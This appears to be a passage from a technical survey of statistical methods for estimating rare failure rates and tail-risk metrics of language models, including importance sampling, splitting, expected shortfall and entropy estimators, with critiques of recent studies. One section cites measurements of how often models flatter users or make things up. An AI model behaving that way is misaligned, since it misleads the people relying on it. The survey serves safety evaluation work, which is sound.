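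They also studied the limit where p goes to zero for a normally distributed quantity that must exceed a high threshold, using the normal proposal closest to the distribution of failures. As p shrinks, this proposal's exp(D) approaches about 1.5, whereas direct sampling needs many times 1/p draws. But the proposal is so narrow that its weights have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once the sample is large enough for both methods to work.

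### Diagnostics and a safeguard

The usual check is to estimate the variance from the same draws that produced the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed why this is unreliable. They used 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated the target's total probability, which is exactly 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small as the number of draws grew to a million, but was misleading about the actual error. With 1,000 draws, the highest count of heads is typically about 65. Most of the target's probability lies above that, so the estimate comes out near 0.2.

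The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, suggests a version based on KL divergence for cases where the weights have infinite variance. If one of 10,000 draws has half of the total weight, the usual formula gives about 4 and his version gives about 200.

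Pareto k is the shape parameter of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the largest weights, using the tail fitting of the previous section. When k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and testers commonly treat an estimate as unreliable when k exceeds about 0.7. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a simpler check, the largest weight's average share of the total over repeated samples, and suggest a limit of about 1%.

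Failing one of these checks is a reason to reject an estimate, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because they use only the weights of draws that occurred. In the herbal example, the 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 5,000, no weight is above 2, and the 50 observed failures all have equal weights, so every check passes. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own check. If the target puts half of its probability on one of a million outcomes and the proposal gives them all equal probability, 10,000 draws miss that outcome 99% of the time. All the weights are then 0.5, and the result looks perfect.

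A partial safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the sample from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so with a 10% share the estimate is hardly ever worse than direct counting with a tenth of the sample. The ordinary draws also give a valid upper bound. The company's 10,000 conversations include about 5,000 without a dose question, and if none of them fails, the rule of three bounds their failure rate at 6 in 10,000. That is twice the bound of 3 in 10,000 that testing all 10,000 conversations directly would have given. Importance sampling made the estimate much more precise for failures the company knew about, but it loosened the upper bound on failures the company didn't know about.

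### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event in stages and needs no proposal distribution. Suppose the company wants the probability that a reply exceeds some extreme length. It generates 1,000 replies, keeps the longest 100, and notes the length they all exceed. It copies these 100 until it has 1,000 again. It then changes each copy at random, using a procedure that preserves the distribution of replies above that length, and rejects any change that makes a reply too short to exceed it. The longest 100 of the resulting replies set the length for the next stage.

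If each level has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, six levels reach an event with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million

Each factor comes from a count with relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the factors are independent, their relative variances add up to roughly 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Splitting uses 6,000 draws, while direct sampling would need more than 18 million for the same precision. For an event with probability 1 in a billion, splitting with nine levels gives a relative error of about 28%, and direct sampling would need 12 billion draws to match it.

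These figures assume 1,000 independent draws at each level, but each later set descends from 100 survivors. If the random changes are so slight that the 1,000 draws after each copying are only as informative as 100 independent ones, the relative error rises from 23% to about 68%. Splitting also underestimates the probability, with no visible sign of error, if some failures come from replies that score low until just before they fail, because the early levels discard those replies.

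Eshra and colleagues' staged search over prompts is one of these methods. It uses only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models, whose internals and output probabilities the tester cannot see.

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, splits partly written replies instead of finished ones. Each partial reply carries a weight. At several checkpoints, the method groups the replies by how likely they seem to end in the failure and gives each group the same number of continuations. Suppose 98 of 100 equally weighted partial replies look harmless and 2 look suspicious, and each group gets 50 continuations. The continuations of the harmless replies share a total weight of 0.98, or 0.0196 each, and those of the suspicious replies share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If 5 continuations from the suspicious group and none from the harmless group end in the failure, the estimate is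 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, so a poor grouping only reduces precision. They also report that the method is more efficient than direct sampling on several safety-related tasks. All the text comes from the original model, and the tester can reuse the same replies if the definition of the failure changes. But the 50 suspicious continuations came from only 2 replies, and one failure in the harmless group would add 0.0196 to the estimate, almost ten times its current value. An unbiased estimate can therefore still be too low in most runs.

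### Small models with a known answer

Wu and Hilton set up a test in their 2024 paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and later work has reused it. They took three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or hexadecimal digits. The event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, in which direct sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

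Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. One changed the probability of each input token separately, and the other searched among whole inputs, so it could use combinations of tokens. The other two methods used the model's internal values. One split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. The other fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

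Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The importance sampling method that treats tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that searches whole inputs worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

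Wu and Hilton also describe a case that importance sampling cannot handle, in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces a given hash is hopeless, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Methods that use activations did worse in the test, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in them mainly because they might offer new ways to make rare failures less likely. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, an established method that finds inputs causing the failure and trains the model on them.

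Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the same models and tokens. Their score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the top other token, so the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. They applied splitting to activations drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, which they had fitted to ordinary activations. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than the recombination method's estimates, which tended to be too high. But their estimates varied more from token to token, and some were far too low on the hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the fitted distribution, whose tails did not match the real ones, so running the sampler for longer would not have helped.

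### Scoring estimates when some are zero

The importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. The penalty for these zeros depends on the loss function. Squared error is unsuitable because it is tiny for such small probabilities even when the estimate is wrong by a large factor. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of 1 in a million is a thousand times too high but has a squared error of about 10^−12.

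Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

r − ln r − 1

This loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes their expected loss by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Squared error on a logarithmic scale lacks this property. If the truth is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, the average is about 5 in a million, but the forecaster would minimize the expected squared error on a logarithmic scale by reporting 1 in 10 million.

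Both losses are infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimates x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other tokens. This fit needs the true probabilities of those tokens, which a tester in practice does not have. Their results show how informative each method is after calibration, and the raw estimates may be much worse.

Parulekar and Liu's loss avoids the fit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

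∫ (from p to p̂) of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

multiplied by a factor that puts rare and common events on the same scale. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 2 and ε = 0 this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 it is symmetric.

| Estimate | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss | Parulekar and Liu's loss at α = 1.5, ε near 0 |
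|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 9 | 992 | 59 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 9 | 5.9 | 59 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Finite, set by ε |

The choice of loss can change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose method A is exactly right for nine tokens in ten and 100 times too low for the tenth, while method B is always 10 times too high. Under squared error in log10 probability, A has the lower average loss, 0.4 compared with 1 for B. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, B has the lower average, 1.4 compared with 9.4 for A.

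Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on the loss. On the logarithmic scale, their splitting method beat recombination at all three model sizes. With the symmetric version of their loss, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination did best under the Itakura–Saito loss and under their loss at α = 2, because its errors were mostly overestimates, which these losses penalize less. They advise choosing a method to suit the use, and prefer overestimates in an audit for catastrophic failures.

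That advice is sound, but a tester who fears underestimates can easily multiply any method's results by a safety factor. Low bias and small spread are harder to achieve, and the loss combines them. The penalty for an estimate of zero is also partly arbitrary. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000.

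### Estimates for whole replies

Single tokens are easy to define but rarely dangerous. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies to the harmful requests described earlier. Their proposal mixed the original model with a modified copy that gives harmful replies more often. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for each model.

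With 1,000 replies per request, their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and say 500 replies are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct counting at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the fault was rarest.

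The comparison leaves out every request that drew no harmful reply among its 10,000 direct replies, and importance sampling matters most for those requests. Keeping only requests with at least one harmful reply also makes the remaining direct counts too high for probabilities well below 1 in 10,000.

Some of the estimates are far too small to check by direct sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, so direct sampling would need about 200 billion replies to expect a single harmful one. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero, although one rewording of the request had an estimated probability of 14%. An estimate this low could mean that harmful replies are almost impossible, or that the proposal rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original model would.

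In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories continues a sentence about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their sampler cuts a continuation at a random point, regenerates the rest with the model, and accepts or rejects the result so that hard texts become more common. They ran it at ten strengths favoring harder text and ten favoring easier text, then combined these runs with 200,000 direct samples into one reweighted estimate.

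Dorman and colleagues compared the combined estimate with 4.2 million direct continuations of 100 tokens, which took about the same number of generated tokens. The direct sample had few or no examples in the tails. The combined estimate reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to their size. But when they used only the first half of each run, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own value. They consider the order of magnitude likely to be right, which is less precision than the narrow intervals suggest.

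The sampler also produced examples of the rare outputs. Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a rhinoceros named "Trurururu", and the model assigned such text quite high probability. A developer could use repetition as a warning sign that takes little compute to check.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used importance sampling over questions. They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers could change, giving about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three models, taking the majority answer from several attempts. Errors were heavily clustered. For example, gpt-oss-20b often failed when a problem said that 2/7 of some balls were blue, and that fraction accounted for about 82% of its errors on the template. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors on another template came from problems with one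 cup of water, which it unnecessarily converted into teaspoons.

The method starts from uniform sampling and, over ten rounds, shifts towards the values that appear in failures. It then mixes the uniform distribution back in. Its largest gain was 156, meaning it needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With a 10% uniform share, though, 40 of the 52 reported gains were below five. The largest gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a majority vote over 16 answers, and a vote over four answers on the same template gave a gain of 1.06. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves those that recur on the same questions, which are the ones a proposal distribution can target.

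The method also has to sample some failures before it can improve its proposal. At an error rate of 3 in 10,000, a first round of 10,000 questions contains about three failures. At 1 in 100,000, the "five nines" of the title, it usually contains none, so the proposal doesn't change. Kim and colleagues compared models with error rates from 0.025% to 0.061%, which is between three and four nines. For templates without any failures, they used the ordinary upper bound from a million draws.

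### Where anyone has checked the answers

In each of these four studies, the evidence of accuracy is a comparison of the estimates with direct counts. Dorman and colleagues generated about as many tokens for their direct count as for their estimate, so the count can confirm the estimate only in the part of the range where direct sampling also produced examples.

| Study | Draws behind the estimate | What supplied the truth |
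|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 65,536 inputs per token | 4.3 billion direct runs |
| Angell and colleagues | 1,000 replies per request | 10,000 direct replies per request |
| Dorman and colleagues | About 8 million continuations | 4.2 million direct continuations |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 1 million questions | 1 billion draws from stored answers |

Even the direct counts have limits. At 1 in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs contain about four cases, so the "true" probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers per question and resampled from them, so their "true" probability excludes any error that no stored answer contains. They also reported the best gains only among settings whose intervals contained the true value about 99% of the time, a selection that a tester who didn't know the true value could not make.

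Checking a method at 1 in 10,000 cannot show that it works at 1 in a billion, because the rarer failures might be of a different kind that the proposal distribution or the score does not reach. The strongest available test is to run the method without the direct data, then compare its estimate with the direct count at the lowest probability that counting can still measure. Below that level, agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is some evidence that both are accurate, though both can miss the same failures.

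### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

Red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail, often uses the same tools as importance sampling. Finding one failure is enough for red-teaming, but estimating the failure rate requires knowing how likely each failure is in real use and how likely the search was to produce it. Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the ratio of these two probabilities. Most search methods don't provide that ratio. A prompt that makes the chatbot recommend a lethal dose every time proves that p is above zero, but the prompt's probability in real traffic might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10^30.

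A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that failures are extremely rare, or that they are common in places the search did not look. In the hash example, neither is true. The company can fix a failure as soon as a search finds it, but to decide whether the chatbot is safe enough for a million conversations a day, it needs the failure rate. Estimating that rate requires a known distribution of conversations, correct weights, and some ordinary draws to catch what the proposal leaves out.

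## Evaluation metrics that depend on the tail

Besides the probability of a single failure, developers usually publish averages, percentiles, worst cases and measures of how much two distributions differ. A few extreme outcomes can determine any of these metrics, and a sample that happens to miss them can give a wrong value with a small apparent error.

### The mean of a heavy-tailed quantity

Suppose a company works out what each of 10,000 customer complaints cost it. No complaint costs less than $1, and the probability that one costs more than x dollars is x^(−1.1). The true average is 1.1/0.1, or $11. The largest complaint in the sample typically costs 10,000^(1/1.1), or about $4,300, which is the amount that one complaint in 10,000 exceeds. Complaints that cost more than x dollars contribute a share x^(−0.1) of the average, so 43% of it, or $4.76, comes from complaints that cost more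 than the typical largest one in the sample.

The sample average is unbiased, but it falls below $11 in about 91% of samples, and its median is about $7. A few samples contain enormous complaints and give averages far above $11. The usual standard error is no help because the variance is infinite. The error shrinks only as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many complaints.

In 1956, R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved that no method can give a useful confidence interval for the mean if it must work for every distribution with a finite mean. If a method's 95% interval is valid for all such distributions, then it must contain any given number, such as a billion dollars, at least 95% of the time, whatever the true distribution is.

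The proof uses an extreme case of hidden mass. We mix a tiny share ε of one huge cost into the true distribution, choosing the cost so that the new mean is exactly a billion dollars. A sample of n misses the huge cost with probability (1 − ε)^n, which we can bring as close to 1 as we like by shrinking ε and raising the cost to keep the mean at a billion. The interval must contain a billion on 95% of samples from the mixture. Nearly all of those samples contain only draws from the original distribution, so the interval must also contain a billion on about 95% of samples from it. A useful interval for the mean therefore needs an outside assumption, such as a maximum cost or a known limit on the variance.

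Median of means is a popular robust alternative to the plain average. The tester splits the sample into k groups, averages each group and reports the median of the averages, so one huge complaint can spoil only one group. If the standard deviation σ is finite and k is about 8 · ln(1/δ), the error exceeds

σ · √(32 · ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at most δ. For δ = 1 in a million that is 21σ/√n. For the plain average, a finite variance alone guarantees only 1,000σ/√n.

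The method limits the effect of large values in the sample but can't correct for large values the sample missed. In the complaints example, the median of ten group averages is typically about $6, which is further from $11 than the plain average is, because a group of 1,000 misses more of the tail than the full sample of 10,000 does. The guarantee also depends on σ, which is infinite here and which the tester would rarely know.

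The company can instead report a capped average, counting every complaint at no more than $1,000. The true capped average is $5.99, and the standard error from 10,000 complaints is $0.33. The company can also report how many complaints exceeded the cap, about five on average, and an ordinary upper bound on the probability that a complaint does so. It still does not know the average cost of complaints above the cap.

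### Quantiles and expected shortfall

In a test of 1,000 answers, the worst 1% is only ten answers. The 99th percentile of loss marks where those ten begin but doesn't measure how far past that point they go. Expected shortfall, which many papers call CVaR or tail value at risk, is the average loss over those ten.

For a quantity X where high values are bad, and a worst fraction a, it equals the smallest value over all thresholds c of

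c + (average of (X − c)₊)/a

where (X − c)₊ is the amount by which X exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. The best c is the quantile itself. This formula, which R. T. Rockafellar and S. Uryasev published in 2000, also explains the bias of the usual estimate. On a sample, the minimisation picks whichever c gives the lowest result for those particular answers, so the estimate is too low on average.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple standard error. Raise every score below the quantile to the quantile, take the standard deviation of the result, and divide it by a√n. With k answers in the worst fraction, the square of this is about

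(variance among the worst k + (1 − a) · (shortfall − quantile)²)/k

The first term comes from differences among the worst answers, and the second from uncertainty about where the worst fraction begins.

Suppose reply lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 tokens. The table gives each metric's average value, plus or minus its standard error.

| Metric | From 1,000 replies | From 10,000 replies |
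|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 ± 32 | 1,000 ± 10 |
| 99th percentile | 4,605 ± 315 | 4,605 ± 99 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 5,605 ± 446 | 5,605 ± 141 |
| Longest reply | 7,485 ± 1,280 | 9,788 ± 1,280 |

With 1,000 replies, the shortfall estimate here has a bias of about 50 tokens, a ninth of its standard error. Both are larger when the tail is heavier. The costliest 1% of complaints account for two thirds of the average cost, so the expected shortfall for complaints is about as hard to estimate as the mean.

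Now suppose the company compares two models on 1,000 answers each, and a judge scores severity from 0 to 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 40 | 36 |
| Average of the ten worst answers | 52 | 46 |
| Standard deviation of those ten | 10 | 8 |
| Standard error of the shortfall | 4.9 | 4.0 |

Model A looks worse by 6 points, but the standard error of the difference is 6.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18. Detecting a true difference of 6 points 80% of the time would take about 8,800 answers per model.

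Even that interval is optimistic, because it reflects only the variation in the sample. If 3 in 1,000 of model A's answers scored 100, a test of 1,000 answers would include none of them 5% of the time. Those answers would make up 30% of the worst 1% and raise the true shortfall to at least 66, above the 62 at the top of model A's 95% interval. The company can at least calculate this worst case when the scale is bounded. Because expected shortfall is an average, Bahadur and Savage's theorem applies to it too if there is no maximum score.

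### Ranking language models by their worst answers

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, brought these measures from finance to language-model rankings. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score per answer, using 5,000 samples, and compared models by stochastic dominance. One model dominates another to the first order if its score is higher at every quantile. It dominates to the second order if its worst p% of answers have a higher average score for every p up to 100. Real models rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the researchers ranked models by how badly each pair violated the conditions. Flan-T5 came sixth by average win rate, the common method at the time, and close to last by every other ranking they tried.

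*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) is a larger comparison of eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges rated each reply for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the paper combines these ratings into one harm score per reply on a logarithmic scale. Its main metric is the expected shortfall of the worst 5%, about 45 prompts per model. It estimates the metric's uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 901 prompts with replacement and recomputes the metric each time.

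Shortfall ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.00) to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B (6.89 to 10.17). The bootstrap separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models, which is good for 45 prompts in the tail. Using the same prompts for every model helped, because some prompts are harder for all of them. But resampling can't produce a reply worse than the worst one in the data, so the intervals don't account for a hidden score like the one in the example above.

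The results of Abhishek and colleagues only weakly support their argument that averages hide tail risk. Average and shortfall rank the eleven models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and the intervals for those two mostly overlap. Both measures rank gpt-oss-120b as safer than DeepSeek-Chat, although they present this pair as one on which shortfall changes the decision. The interval for the difference in shortfall between these two models, −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero.

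The scale also matters a lot. The shortfalls of ten of the eleven models lie between 0.96 and 1.00 on a harm score from 0 to 1, but range from 3.5 to 8.4 on a logarithmic scale.

Expected shortfall can also add nothing to the mean. If each reply either passes or fails, and 1 in 1,000 fails, the worst 5% of replies contains every failure and the shortfall is 0.001/0.05, twenty times the failure rate. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, that the shortfall moves exactly with the mean when the probability of any less-than-perfect result is below the chosen fraction. Shortfall adds information only if bad results differ in severity and are common enough to fill that fraction. For toxicity scores, Zhou favours shortfall over tail shape, which distinguished models no better than simpler measures did, and suggests reporting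 both alongside the mean.

Bourigault and colleagues also reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the shortfall for workflows with several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer. Complete runs rarely reach the steps that lead to the worst results. Their method runs a small pilot, calculates how much each step's uncertainty contributes to the uncertainty of the shortfall, and allocates the remaining queries in proportion. On financial questions with six model calls per run, its mean squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than that of complete runs with the same budget.

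The tester must be able to recreate any step and sample from it directly. A pilot can also miss a rare but serious outcome at some step, which leaves that step with too few queries. To limit this problem, the method mixes the targeted plan with one based on how often runs reach each step. If the pilot misses the outcome, both plans can still give that step too few queries.

### Keeping the shortfall below a limit

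Developers can also limit expected shortfall without retraining the model, using a method from Chen and colleagues (2025). An automatic scorer rates each candidate reply, and the system shows users only replies that score below a cut-off. People rate the replies to a set of calibration prompts, and the method picks the loosest cut-off at which the upper confidence bound on the shortfall of the human ratings stays under the target. The method does not require the scorer to agree with people, but a bad scorer makes the system generate more replies before one passes.

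The experiment tested the method on toxicity with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, 6,000 of them for calibration. The realised shortfall stayed within the target. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it was the scorer, so the experiment did not test how real people's ratings behave.

They also compared their bound, which relies on a normal approximation, with two distribution-free bounds. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the whole observed distribution can be from the true one. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that limit is 1.75 percentage points, so the bound treats the top 1.75% of scores as the maximum possible, which is more than a sixth of the worst 10%. For the worst 1%, the bound equals the maximum possible score until the sample has more than about 18,400 prompts.

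The normal approximation avoids this penalty and was the least wasteful method in the experiments. But the experiments covered only the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts, and even the worst 10% contains 600 calibration prompts. With ten prompts in the tail, the approximation would be much less reliable. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

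Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop that last assumption. Their controller adjusts the cut-off after every reply. After T replies, the shortfall of everything it has let through stays below the target plus C/√T, where C is a constant, even if an adversary picks the prompts. For an average instead of a shortfall, the excess over the target shrinks faster, as 1/T.

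The constant C grows quickly as the worst fraction gets smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the proof gives a C of about 32 for the worst 10% and about 2,600 for the worst 1%. The guarantee for the worst 1% therefore rules nothing out for roughly the first six million replies, since no shortfall on that scale can exceed 1. These are worst-case figures, and the shortfall should be smaller on ordinary traffic. The guarantee covers only the replies already sent and does not limit how bad the next one can be.

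### The worst case found

The maximum depends on a single observation and grows with sample size. In the table of reply lengths, making the test ten times larger raises the longest reply from about 7,500 tokens to 9,800. For the complaints, the same increase multiplies the typical maximum by eight. The standard error of the longest reply stays near 1,280 tokens at both sample sizes, so a larger test measures a different, larger quantity with no gain in precision.

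The worst answer found for each of two models is weak evidence of a difference between them when the samples differ in size. If the models are identical and a tester draws 1,000 answers from one and 10,000 from the other, the larger sample contains the worst answer overall with probability 10,000/11,000, or about 91%.

To match the smaller test, the tester can draw many random samples of 1,000 from the 10,000 answers and average the worst score in each. This average can also be calculated without drawing samples, because the worst of the 10,000 answers is the worst in a sample with probability 10%, the second worst with probability 9%, the third worst with probability 8.1%, and so on. The average is steadier than a raw maximum because it draws on many of the worst answers.

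Averaging the k worst answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves this for scores of individual tokens and uses it to choose among a model's answers. Raising one value can raise the maximum by the same amount, but it raises the average of the k largest values by at most 1/k of that amount.

The largest observed value is still a valid lower bound on the true maximum. If a tester found a reply with a severity of 80, then the model's worst reply is at least that severe. A report of the maximum should include the number of draws and, if the tester searched for bad replies instead of sampling them, a description of the search. If the draws were independent, Wilks's bound also gives an upper confidence bound on how often a worse reply occurs.

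### KL divergence and mutual information

KL divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws x from P, measured in nats. Suppose the company can calculate the probability P(x) that its own chatbot gives to any reply x, but has only N sampled replies from a competitor's chatbot, Q. It wants a lower bound on the KL divergence that holds with confidence 1 − δ, whatever Q is.

McAllester and Stratos proved that such a bound almost never exceeds ln N, however different the chatbots are. The proof uses the mixture

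Q′ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P

1. Q′(x) is at least P(x)/N for every reply x. The ratio P(x)/Q′(x) is therefore at most N, and the KL divergence of P from Q′ is at most ln N.
2. The bound is valid for Q′, so on samples from Q′ it exceeds ln N with probability at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1/4, a sample from Q′ consists entirely of draws from Q.
4. If the bound exceeded ln N on more than 4δ of the samples from Q, it would exceed ln N on more than δ of the samples from Q′, which contradicts step 2.

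So with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound is at most ln N. With a million samples, it can certify at most 13.8 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take about 10^43 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem for a tester who has only samples from both distributions and so knows even less.

The ceiling does not apply when the tester can calculate both probabilities. A developer who penalises a model for moving away from its original version has both models, so they can average ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over replies from the new model.

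Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, such as an article and its translation. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. McAllester and Stratos prove a ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 nats on lower bounds estimated from N samples with 99% confidence, or about 33 nats for a million samples. Their proof uses entropy, the average of −ln P(x), because the mutual information of two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either.

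The argument uses an altered distribution that keeps the most common outcomes, a multiple of N² of them, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of others. Rare outcomes hardly ever repeat in a sample of N under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. The altered distribution has a limited number of outcomes, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of that number.

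They also tested the estimators on pairs of correlated normal variables with a known mutual information, training each one on batches of 128 samples, for which ln N is 4.85.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (CPC) | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

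The contrastive estimator, which is common in training image and speech models, cannot exceed ln N by construction. MINE and the Donsker–Varadhan estimator exceed ln N only by giving up any guarantee, and they are unstable. All of these results overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tuned each method to come as close as possible to the known answer.

McAllester and Stratos propose the difference of entropies as an alternative. The cross-entropy of any model M, which is the average of −ln M(x) over draws from the true distribution, is an upper bound on that distribution's entropy. If −ln M(x) never exceeds F, the average over N samples is within F · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. With F = 100 nats and 10,000 samples, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.4 nats, so the upper bound is useful even when the entropy is very large. Outcomes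 missing from the sample have little effect, because outcomes with a total probability of 1/N can change the average by at most F/N.

Mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus its entropy given the other. Estimating it by subtracting one upper bound on entropy from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on its true value. The estimate was 55 bits for English–German sentence pairs and 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles. Guaranteeing that the mutual information is at least 83 nats would take about 10^17 article pairs. For randomly shuffled pairs, which should have zero mutual information, the estimate was about −2.5 bits, a reasonable indication of its error.

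Ozair and colleagues suggest replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a hidden 1/N of the probability changes the Wasserstein distance by at most 1/N of the largest possible distance between outcomes, so there is no logarithmic ceiling. The tester must first choose how to measure distance between replies or images, and the estimate still converges slowly when outcomes have many dimensions.

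### Entropy from ten answers

Evaluators use entropy to flag answers that a language model may have made up. They ask the model the same question, usually only about ten times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Entropy calculated from the observed share of each answer is too low on average. If a model gives ten answers with equal probability, the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the estimate from ten samples averages 1.77 because some answers don't appear and others repeat. With fifty equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.91 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

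An established correction to the entropy estimate, by the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen, uses the Good–Turing estimate. In the doctor's question from earlier, one answer was given six times, another twice and two once each. The obvious estimate of the entropy is 1.09 nats. The estimated missing mass is 0.2, so the correction first shrinks each observed share by a fifth. It then divides each answer's contribution by the chance that an answer with that probability would appear in ten tries, to make up for similarly likely answers that did not appear. The result is 1.42 nats. The method breaks down when all ten answers differ, because the estimated missing mass is then 1.

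McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, replace the Good–Turing step. They first estimate how many outcomes are still unseen. They then find a missing mass m such that, if m is spread over the unseen outcomes and the rest over the observed ones, a sample of the same size would leave an average mass of m unseen. In simulations with ten samples from each of 72 distributions, their estimator had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible outcomes than samples. A variant ranked third among the methods they compared for spotting wrong answers from language models, and only one of the two methods ahead of it uses entropy. With so few samples, the estimated number of unseen outcomes is itself a guess, so the method gives good point estimates but not bounds.

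### Scoring rules

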